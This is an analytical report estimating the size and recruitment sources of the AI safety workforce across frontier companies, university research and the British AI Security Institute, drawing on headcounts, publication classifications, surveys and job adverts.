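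Google Scholar offers a partial check on how complete the lists are, because researchers choose their own subject tags. In 2022 about 45 researchers used the tag "AI governance", and McAleese found only about eight who did not work at an organisation already on the list. This suggests that the list covered that group fairly well. By 2025 more than 300 people used the tag, but McAleese did not report how many of them the list missed. Checking would take little work, and repeating the check for tags such as "robustness" or "machine learning security" would test the list on people who may have had no contact with the community.

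It is also risky to take the number of community recruits from one source and the total workforce from another. An earlier estimate that McAleese collected in 2022 put the number of highly engaged effective altruists in 2021 at about 2,000, of whom 450 worked on AI safety. McAleese's own count of the entire field in 2022 was 363. Dividing 450 by 363 would give a community share of 124 per cent. The two sources presumably defined the field differently; one may have included part-time or support staff. Hilton thought about 800 people worked in such complementary roles, besides the 400 working directly on the problem, but was very unsure of the 800 figure.

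### Estimates for 2026

Nobody appears to have published a new organisation-by-organisation count for 2026. If the technical workforce kept growing at 21 to 30 per cent a year, a list compiled using McAleese's method would have reached roughly 730 to 785 FTEs by autumn 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and such a list would miss the same people McAleese's did.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks, far more than the 2025 total of 1,100 it cites. It says that total, from McAleese's list, may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. This description is slightly too strict, since the list includes OpenAI and several ordinary university groups. 80,000 Hours does not break its own estimate down by employer or show how it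 reached it.

Still, a few thousand is plausible because the lists leave out many kinds of workers. In a workforce of 3,000, the people McAleese counted would make up little more than a third, and the share recruited through the community would depend mostly on people who aren't on any public list.

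## Safety teams at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models, and they seldom publish the size of their safety teams. Nearly all figures are outsiders' estimates or remarks by staff. Two figures for the same company can differ more than tenfold, mainly because people disagree about which jobs count as safety work. The definition also affects the share of staff counted as recruited from the community, because a team that studies alignment probably hires from different places than a team that bans abusive accounts.

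### Headcounts since 2022

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas and Eli, estimated in August 2022 that OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers and that DeepMind's two alignment teams had 20 to 25 full-time equivalents. It listed about 35 technical staff for Anthropic, with a question mark, and didn't separate safety research from other work.

Those estimates add up to 85 or 90 people. McAleese's 2025 estimate for the same three companies was 85, which would suggest that the teams hadn't grown in three years, but that is hard to believe, at least for DeepMind. In August 2024, DeepMind staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, reported that their teams had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. When asked how big the teams were,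 a member of staff said that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries.

Together, the two growth rates mean that the teams nearly doubled. If they grew to 30 to 50 people, they would have had about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023, which fits Thomas and Eli's estimate. DeepMind's growth is therefore the best documented of any company's, although the figures exclude staff who work on present-day harms or on making models resist adversarial inputs.

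Anthropic's numbers are vaguer. In early 2025 Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety team, thought Anthropic's safety team was probably substantially larger than DeepMind's. If so, McAleese's estimate of 40 for Anthropic is likely too low. Shah also thought OpenAI's team had been about the size of DeepMind's before people started to leave.

The largest estimate comes from Olson's Bloomberg column. She counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 per cent of the companies' combined staff of more than 11,000, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together. *Safety's rounding error* notes that the count has no definition of safety.

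The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys AI companies on the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team that focuses mainly on technical safety research. For the July 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, xAI reported three safety engineers and one person in product safety. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, replied that the information was confidential. OpenAI mentioned "multiple teams" but gave no number. In the December 2025 edition, Z.ai put the figure at 20 to 30, while OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams without their sizes.

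Z.ai was again the only company to give a number in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Meta named two teams, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and the other for AI security. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

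| Company | Date | Estimated staff | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2022 | 30 | Alignment |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 200 | Not defined |
| Anthropic | August 2022 | About 35 | All technical work |
| Google DeepMind | August 2022 | 20–25 | Alignment |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30–50 | Alignment, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities |
| xAI | July 2025 | 4 | Safety research, jailbreak prevention |
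| xAI | March 2026 | 2–3 | Not defined |
| Z.ai | December 2025 | 20–30 | Evaluation, safety, post-training |
| Z.ai | July 2026 | More than 10 | Product safety |

None of these figures clearly includes policy staff, and only the two given without a definition might include people who protect the companies' own systems from hackers.

### How the boundary changes the answer

Z.ai's figure appears to have halved in seven months because the company changed what it counted. In December it counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together. Post-training adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, and much of this work has nothing to do with safety. In July the company counted only its Safety Center, which works on jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers.

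The figures for OpenAI vary more. In early 2023 one critic of the field put its scalable alignment team, which studied how to supervise systems more capable than people, at about seven. Thomas and Eli's figure of 30, from a few months earlier, covered all alignment researchers. McAleese's 2025 figure was 15, and Olson's in March 2026 was about 200. Most of the gap between these last two probably comes from differences in who was counted, since growth from 15 to 200 in a matter of months would have attracted notice, though OpenAI may well have hired many safety staff in between.

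OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams also vary. In both December 2025 and July 2026, the company told the Future of Life Institute that it had groups for interpretability, alignment evaluations, dangerous capability evaluations, oversight and control, and a few other subjects. Only the July list included Preparedness, which tracks catastrophic risks from areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI had set up that team in 2023, so counting the teams on each list would wrongly suggest that the company had added one between the two dates.

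At Google, frontier safety, the work of assessing and limiting severe risks from the company's models, has spread beyond DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by the team's leaders (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), reports that much of this work took place inside the team in 2024 but was spread over "a huge number of teams across Google" by 2026. Counting only the original team will miss most of the growth, but counting everyone involved will include engineers whose existing jobs acquired a safety component. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* also lists a mitigations team, whose tasks include banning accounts and training models to refuse harmful requests.

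Banks, social networks and online shops employ people to ban accounts, detect fraud and defend networks. An AI company can hire people who have done this work elsewhere and have never visited LessWrong. Alignment teams in 2022 had no comparable pool of experienced outsiders.

Suppose a company employs 40 alignment researchers, 30 of them community recruits, and 160 people in misuse prevention and security, 16 of them community recruits. The community-recruited share is 75 per cent if only the alignment researchers count and 23 per cent if everyone does. If the company then moves its security department into a new "safety" division, the published share could fall sharply without any new hires. Ben West's impression that EAs make up under a quarter of trust and safety teams is compatible with community recruits being a large majority of alignment researchers.

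If Olson's count of 373 company staff replaced McAleese's 90, the combined share of companies, universities and governments in the 2025 technical workforce would be about 63 per cent instead of 46. But nobody has an equally broad count for 2022, when OpenAI, Google and Meta already employed people to keep their products from causing harm, so the 63 per cent can't be used to measure how much the share rose.

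### Job requirements and recruitment

DeepMind's alignment teams have described their hiring in most detail. When they advertised on the EA Forum in 2022, they didn't require a PhD for engineering roles, and software engineers didn't need experience in machine learning. Research scientists could in principle apply without a PhD if they had comparable skill, but the teams didn't expect such candidates. One team also wanted cognitive scientists to run experiments with human subjects, and was open to people who cared about harms other than existential risk.

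Applicants didn't need to have read hundreds of blog posts about alignment either. So even before ChatGPT, the teams were willing to hire people from outside the community, although the advert appeared where community members were most likely to see it. The 2025 advert repeated most of these terms, and the team posted it on the Alignment Forum.

The latest advert, *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), is more explicit about beliefs. It lists "mission alignment" first among the qualities the team especially wants. Team members accept that AGI might come soon, that it poses unprecedented and potentially existential risks, and that they have a responsibility to act. Applicants who have never held a job related to extreme risks from AI need to explain why they want to move into the field.

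The rest of the process resembles hiring at any technology company. Applicants submit a CV and are encouraged to add a short note on why they want the job and would be a good fit. Those who pass the screening have a short interview, then about four longer ones on a range of topics, and finally meetings to match them with a team. Candidates can use AI coding agents in the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect that most who don't will fail.

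This is direct hiring by any definition, but a test of mission alignment probably favours community recruits. Someone who ran an EA student group can easily show long-standing concern about AI, whereas a database engineer has to explain a change of direction. The post also assumes that readers already know roughly how company safety teams differ from other AGI safety work, and it recommends an 80,000 Hours podcast for Shah's views. But since 2023 many people have come to worry about AGI through newspapers, colleagues or the models themselves, so passing the test is weak evidence about how any one person entered the field.

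The skills in demand may be having the opposite effect. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin, who hosts that podcast, that the team knew what safety measures it wanted but found it hard to fit them into Gemini, Google's main model, because a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect speed, languages or something else Google cares about. The team now needed more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper. This meant more emphasis on software engineering than on machine learning research.

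There are far more software engineers than alignment researchers, so a shift towards engineering should widen the pool of outsiders. It is uncertain how much this happened at DeepMind. Shah said that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time, and engineers still had to show that they cared about the mission.

People also join safety teams without applying from outside. A manager can transfer an engineer from another product, as must have happened at Google when frontier safety spread across the company. A company can also buy a start-up and take on its whole staff. Transfers and acquisitions add to the headcount, but they don't show why the people involved first took up safety.

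Safety teams can also hire experienced staff from other companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers from competitors. Engineers who came to build models don't belong in the AI safety workforce. Anthropic's reputation may have attracted others to safety work for the first time, and anyone classifying how they entered the field would have to decide whether that reputation counts as a community influence.

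Job adverts can't replace staff lists. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, warns that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. A single listing for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none.

### Where leaders and staff came from

Anthropic has the best-known ties to effective altruism of the three companies. According to Contrary Research, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei were OpenAI's vice-presidents for research and for safety and policy, respectively, before they founded Anthropic in 2021. It names six other co-founders who came from OpenAI, including Jack Clark and the interpretability researcher Christopher Olah. A dataset that recorded only each founder's last employer would list OpenAI for all eight and would not show what drew any of them to safety. Dario Amodei, for example, had already co-written *Concrete Problems in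 AI Safety* in 2016, while at Google.

The community's funding of Anthropic is easier to trace. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longstanding funder of work on existential risk, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million the following year. Anthropic has also hired from the movement's institutions, including Carlsmith from Open Philanthropy. But investors' beliefs are poor evidence of how staff entered the field, especially staff who joined four years later.

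Anthropic now describes its history without mentioning effective altruism. In its 2026 reply to the Future of Life Institute, it traced its safety teams to its "origin as a safety research lab". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated. Neither statement shows how the company's staff entered the field.

DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety in 2010, before anyone coined the term "effective altruism". The subject barely existed then outside the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Yudkowsky's institute, which later became MIRI, so the founders could still have had rationalist contacts. DeepMind set up an AGI safety team in 2016, and Shah, who had worked on AI safety since 2017, joined later.

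OpenAI's public account is less detailed. It lists Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as head of Alignment, but includes nothing about what brought either of them to AI safety.

### Coding one author list

A paper's author list looks like a convenient sample of safety staff. For example, a June 2026 interpretability paper from a collaboration involving Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists 14 authors, three of them as primary contributors and four as advisers. A coder might begin with this list and what DeepMind's safety team and its leader have published about the team's work and hiring.

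| Information about each author | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Employer before DeepMind | 0 | 14 |
| Highest degree | 1 | 13 |
| Year of first AI safety work | 1 | 13 |
| What led to that work | 0 | 14 |

Both known entries are for Shah, one of the advisers, who has a PhD and started safety research in 2017. On this evidence, the share of community recruits on the list could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

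CVs and personal websites should fill in most of the employers and degrees. They would help less with the last row, because a doctorate followed by a job at DeepMind is as ambiguous as Hobbhahn's PhD, and many researchers have never written about how they got into AI safety.

The author list is also a doubtful sample of the safety workforce. Because the paper was a collaboration, some of its authors may work mainly on building models. Staff who review risk assessments or maintain monitoring systems may never be named on a paper. Author lists therefore tend to consist mainly of research staff, who probably came from the community more often than the engineers and security specialists around them did.

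### Departures

Many safety staff left OpenAI when the Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic, and the next large wave left in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. If the group had been about as large as the 30 alignment researchers of 2022, about 15 would have remained, which is McAleese's figure for 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI was also hiring.

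John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety, left later that year. A move like Schulman's counts as a new hire and changes the mix at both companies, but it doesn't change the safety workforce as a whole, because the same person is still doing safety work. Many former members of DeepMind's team likewise work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Farquhar and Shah.

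The faster a company hires, the less departures affect its mix of staff. Fortune (2026) published estimates of how many research and advanced engineering staff joined each company for every one who left. In 2025, the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. These ratios cover all such staff, and safety teams may differ. If safety teams have similar ratios, Anthropic's mix depends almost entirely on whom it hires, while DeepMind's could also change substantially if community recruits tend to leave.

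The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Two resignations are too few to change the make-up of either company's staff.

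The community's share of safety staff at the companies could fall if more of them act on Yoshua Bengio's appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October. People who took up the subject because they feared a catastrophe seem more likely to leave than people who took a security job for the salary, and the first group probably includes more community recruits. If those who left went to nonprofits or universities, the community's share of the whole field would stay the same until the companies replaced them.

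### The White House accord

A political agreement may bring the next change in company headcounts. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

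Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have safety teams, so they could comply by renaming or reorganising them. The agreement could create more new jobs at Nvidia and at SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. With such a short deadline, companies are more likely to transfer staff or hire people already in the industry than to search at length for specialists. If the new teams are mostly compliance and security staff, a broad count of the AI safety workforce in 2027 will include many more direct hires and a lower community-recruited share, but a count limited to alignment research may hardly change.

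## University groups and academic authors

Universities rarely publish the size of their AI safety groups, but a researcher can choose a set of publications, decide which ones are about safety, and count the people who wrote them. This works better for universities than for companies, where many safety staff never publish.

Authors are harder to convert into full-time equivalents (FTEs), because nobody records how they divide their time. Suppose 4,000 people wrote a safety paper last year. They would add up to 400 FTEs if they spent a tenth of their time on safety, and 2,000 if they spent half.

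Growing teams can also distort the count. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied computer science papers on arXiv, a repository of preprints (papers shared before peer review). The average paper had 2.6 authors in 2010–12 and 4.8 in 2023–25, so adding up the names on each paper would make the workforce behind the same amount of research look much larger. But Li and colleagues also counted each person only once, and they attributed nearly all the growth in papers across computer science as a whole to growth in the number of people writing them.

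Some safety research never reaches a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that new work often appears as preprints and blog posts, so they added papers from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise adds papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites to those in a general database. Counts based on conferences alone probably miss more community recruits than outsiders, since a MATS fellow is more likely than a professor of computer vision to publish on the Alignment Forum. McAleese's lists of organisations have roughly the opposite bias.

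### Safety papers at the main conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Their number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the thirteenfold rise in safety's share is a better measure of its popularity than the 38-fold rise in the number of safety papers.

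Silva and Oduro asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the safety abstracts named Black communities. They deliberately used the narrow definition of safety that prevails in AI companies' safety frameworks. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.

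Silva and Oduro used language models for most of the sorting. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They instructed it to keep doubtful cases, and it put 3,172 papers in the safety class. A second DeepSeek model then checked whether safety was a main goal of each paper or only a side note. Removing the papers where it was only a side note left 2,182.

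To check the results, Silva and Oduro repeated both steps on samples with a model from a different family. At the first step, the two models agreed about whether to keep a paper 98 per cent of the time. At the second, they agreed on 85 per cent of papers. One of the researchers then judged the disagreements and agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 second-step cases. This check can't catch papers that both models got wrong.

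*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, tracks three of the same conferences and shows a similar rise, from 26 safety papers in 2020 to 744 in 2025. In 2026 the total reached 999, or 8.3 per cent of accepted papers, before the third conference of the year had taken place. The two projects' results only partly confirm each other, because both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes.

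Between 2022 and 2025, the post's annual count of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744, while McAleese's technical headcount roughly doubled. Some of the gap may come from safety organisations sending more of their work to conferences, but most probably comes from authors who don't work at any organisation on McAleese's list. Academic interest began well before ChatGPT. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds that annual publications had been growing since 2016.

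### Authors and their collaborators

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, counts authors as well as papers. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

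An author counted as "pure safety" if all the keywords in that person's papers came from the safety list. Of the 9,634 such authors, only 1,233 had two or more papers in the collection, and the other 8,401 had one. Some of those with one paper are presumably doctoral students starting a career in safety, and others may have helped with a single experiment. Some had probably written more, because the collection lacks the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

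Neither figure is a good headcount. The 9,634 includes people who were in the field only briefly, and the 1,233 leaves out many newcomers, who matter for a claim about recent recruitment. A further 2,328 repeat authors had keywords from both lists. Some of them may work mainly on safety, because people who write more papers are more likely to mention something like fairness in at least one.

The keywords were also broad. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on papers that appeared in both collections. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro, using a narrower definition, labelled only 27 per cent as safety and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning. If the same proportion held for authors, the count of 9,634 authors would fall to about 2,600.

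Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations are between authors in the same field. They included authors with at least two papers and counted a tie between any two who had written together. Their results imply that about 47 of every 100 ties joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. The method inflates the figure somewhat, because co-authors share their joint paper's keywords and so tend to get the same label.

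The 83.1 per cent figure measures AI safety's separation from AI ethics, the field concerned with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, not how closed the effective altruist network is. A safety researcher in Beijing who has never heard of effective altruism, and who works only with other safety researchers, raises the figure as much as a LessWrong regular does.

### Counts by country and institution

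The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a far broader definition. The latest edition of its *AI safety* page covers English-language articles published from 2019 to 2024. These are the five leading countries by authors' affiliation.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
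| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |

American articles make up 21 per cent of the total, so there must be roughly 56,000 articles in all. Carnegie Mellon University leads the institutions with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, MIT with 452 and Stanford with 445. The ten leading companies include Microsoft, IBM and the German engineering firm Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

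Bosch's place among them fits ETO's definition of safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines it as research aimed at making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness (whether a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), explanations of a model's decisions, biased data and much research on how people use AI. A paper on helping a self-driving car recognise pedestrians in fog could count. ETO staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then ETO trained a classifier to apply the definition to the rest. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about the previous edition, called the definition "very broad" and warned that the classifier produces some false positives.

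The total is also large because ETO searches a huge body of scholarly literature, while Silva and Oduro covered ten conferences. In the previous edition, safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. Silva and Oduro found a larger share at the leading conferences in 2025, even though they used a narrower definition.

Under ETO's definition, community recruits must be a very small share of authors. Even if everyone on McAleese's 2025 lists were a community recruit, they would be a small minority of the people who wrote the 56,000 articles. But the share would already have been low before the new employers began hiring, as with Hilton's broader count of academics.

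### New people or new labels

The number of safety papers could have grown because new people took up the subject, because established researchers switched to it, or because researchers began to call their existing work safety research. This relabelling can make the community's share appear to fall when it has risen.

Suppose researchers count 100 safety authors in 2020, 60 of them community recruits, and 300 in 2025, 120 of them community recruits. The share of community recruits seems to have dropped from 60 per cent to 40. But suppose 100 of the authors counted in 2025 were already doing the same research in 2020, when it was called robustness, and none of them came through the community. Including them in the 2020 count would bring it to 200 authors, 60 of them community recruits, so the share would have risen from 30 per cent to 40.

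Silva and Oduro's rules allow something close to this. Silva and Oduro class research on the robustness of narrow image-recognition models as reliability, but the same kind of research on language models as safety. A professor who spent 2020 finding ways to make image classifiers label a panda as a gibbon, and who now finds ways to make chatbots give dangerous instructions, has moved from reliability to safety with much the same skills and perhaps the same grant.

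Most of the growth is also in subjects that attract researchers for many reasons. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers deal mainly with scheming and deception, control of untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva and Oduro found no description of any harm in 37 per cent of the safety papers. Someone may study a model's inner workings out of fear of catastrophe or out of curiosity, and only the first motive fits the usual idea of an AI safety worker.

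Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how ideal agents would reason and act, is the oldest kind of community research and was long MIRI's speciality. The number of conference papers on it rose slightly, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent because other work grew much faster.

Even careful classifiers disagree about which papers count as safety research. In Silva and Oduro's results, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 are on interpretability and related work, while *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds that adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Only a few dozen safety papers appeared each year at that time, so a handful of borderline cases could account for the difference. Any claim about growth since then uses those same small totals as its baseline.

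Some people in the field have tried to separate safety work from work that would have happened anyway. In the discussion of *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, one of its compilers called Dan Hendrycks's papers "very borderline". The compiler thought the work was good but would exist even if nobody did research out of concern for transformative AI. The test is sensible in principle, but it requires guessing what a researcher would otherwise have done. Hendrycks now runs a safety organisation, and his case shows how badly an outsider could misjudge a researcher's motives from a list of papers.

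A more practical test would be to check what people who wrote safety papers in 2025 had published by 2020. If most had already written about robustness, security or interpretability, much of the growth would be relabelling or a modest change of topic. If most had published in distant areas of machine learning, they switched to safety. If most had published nothing, they were new to research. No such study seems to exist.

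Li and colleagues did something similar for all of computer science. They matched arXiv's first-time authors from 2010 to 2024 with other databases and found that roughly three-quarters had already published elsewhere. So although about two-thirds of the people who posted computer science papers to arXiv in 2025 had first done so after 2021, many of them may not have been new to research. If safety is at all similar, many first-time safety authors will be established researchers, though the rate could be quite different in a field so popular with students.

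Relabelling can't explain all of the growth from a few dozen papers in 2020 to more than a thousand in 2025. Far too few people wrote the 2020 papers to have produced all the later ones, so many other researchers must either have switched to safety or have already been doing work that only later counted as safety. Both groups probably include a smaller share of community recruits than the 2020 authors did, but only the researchers who switched represent a change in who does the work.

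### How university groups recruit and who pays

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was founded to work on AI safety, so its applicants probably already had some interest in the subject. By contrast, Mila, a Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, was a leading centre for deep learning long before Bengio turned to safety. A student who joined Mila in 2020 to study language models and later followed a supervisor into safety would not count as a community recruit under the entry-route rule.

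*How much of ML research is about AI safety* credits Mila with leading 46 safety papers, second to MATS with 48. Mila's count is inflated because the classifier sometimes named it as the lead organisation when a member had only co-authored or mentored the work. The classifier was stricter with companies. Google DeepMind led 42 papers by this count but had at least one author on 107, and OpenAI had an author on 74. Company and university researchers therefore often write together, so a count of conference authors includes company researchers as well as academics.

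Doctoral students typically apply to a university department or to a professor with a funded place. Those selecting them look at grades, research experience and references, much as they would for any other computer science topic. This is direct hiring through a university's ordinary channels, but an applicant may have chosen the topic because of a campus AI safety club or advice from 80,000 Hours, as Ethan Perez's and Marius Hobbhahn's careers suggest. Applicants usually write a statement about why they want to do the research, which could help a coder identify such influences, but universities keep those statements private.

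Joining an established researcher also seems to help newcomers stay. Li and colleagues found that first-time computer science authors with an experienced co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those on teams of only newcomers. This may simply be because stronger students find experienced co-authors. Still, a professor who moves into safety with five doctoral students probably adds more researchers who stay in the field than five students who write one paper together.

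Only part of the funding for academic safety research is known. The LessWrong post reports a search of the acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of known safety funders. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120, or about 5 per cent, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. The true figures are higher, because the search covered only the first part of each acknowledgements section. The search also left out ordinary sources of research money, such as national science agencies, which probably funded much of the rest.

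The same search comes closest to directly measuring the community's shrinking role in published research. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 per cent. Nine papers are too few for a baseline, but the post lists a total of about 600 papers with such backing across all years. Subtracting the 150 from 2026 leaves about 450 of the roughly 1,330 safety papers published before then, or about a third. If the post applied the same test throughout, the 2026 share was about half the average for the previous seven years.

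This large fall supports the popular claim, at least for conference authors. But the list of safety organisations includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the safety ecosystem as measured includes an engineer whom DeepMind hired through an ordinary advert and excludes a doctoral student who took up the subject through an EA group and lives on a university stipend. The figures also count papers rather than people, and a funder may back only one of a paper's six authors. Researchers with no visible tie to safety institutions wrote most of the new papers, so the community-recruited share probably fell, but the figures don't establish by how much.

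### What mainstream researchers know about safety

Surveys of the wider machine learning profession give indirect evidence of where these authors came from. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The idea is central to *Superintelligence*, so anyone who entered the field through the community's reading lists would almost certainly know it.

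According to Field's summary, 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well.

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

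The last idea is Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Knowing it is probably the best sign that someone has read rationalist writing for a long time, and it was the idea respondents were least familiar with. Yet 77 per cent of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many AI experts evidently take these risks seriously without having read much of the community's work.

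Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, along with about 100 doctoral students, and estimates that 10 per cent replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only about ten were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. People already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer, and if so, the wider profession knows even less about safety ideas than the survey suggests. Not knowing a term can also mean little, since 43 per cent had never heard of "empirical risk minimisation", a standard idea in machine learning theory, or had only heard of it.

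The survey suggests that universities have a large pool of potential safety researchers with little exposure to the community. It can't show that the people who moved into safety were typical of that pool. If a fifth of machine learning researchers know instrumental convergence well, those thousands of people could have written every safety paper at the 2025 conferences.

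## Government AI safety institutes

Governments employed almost nobody in AI safety before 2023, so nearly everyone at a government AI institute joined during the period the popular claim covers. Some were new to AI safety, but others had already worked on it at companies or nonprofits. Most of the evidence is British because Britain's AI Security Institute publishes far more about its staff than its foreign counterparts.

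### How many people work at the British institute

The technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth measured growth by adding up the researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reports a total of 168 years by January 2024, when the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers. That averages about seven years each, so most of them were probably well into careers in AI, though not necessarily in AI safety.

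| Date | Staff | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in DSIT |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers |
| March 2026 | Around 250 | All staff |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | "Employees" |
| June 2026 | Approximately 200 | All staff, over 100 of them technical |

The May 2026 figure, from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), almost certainly covers only the technical staff. The institute's website listed "100+ technical staff" at about the same time, and DSIT's annual report (2026) also puts the technical team at over 100. The June figures come from the AI Security Institute's job advert *Director AISI*, which describes an organisation that also includes policy, operations, delivery and national security staff.

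The gap between 250 and 200 is harder to explain. The higher figure comes from an earlier advert, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. The institute may have shrunk, or one advert may have included contractors and staff on loan. The evidence best supports a total of 200 to 250 people, about half of them technical.

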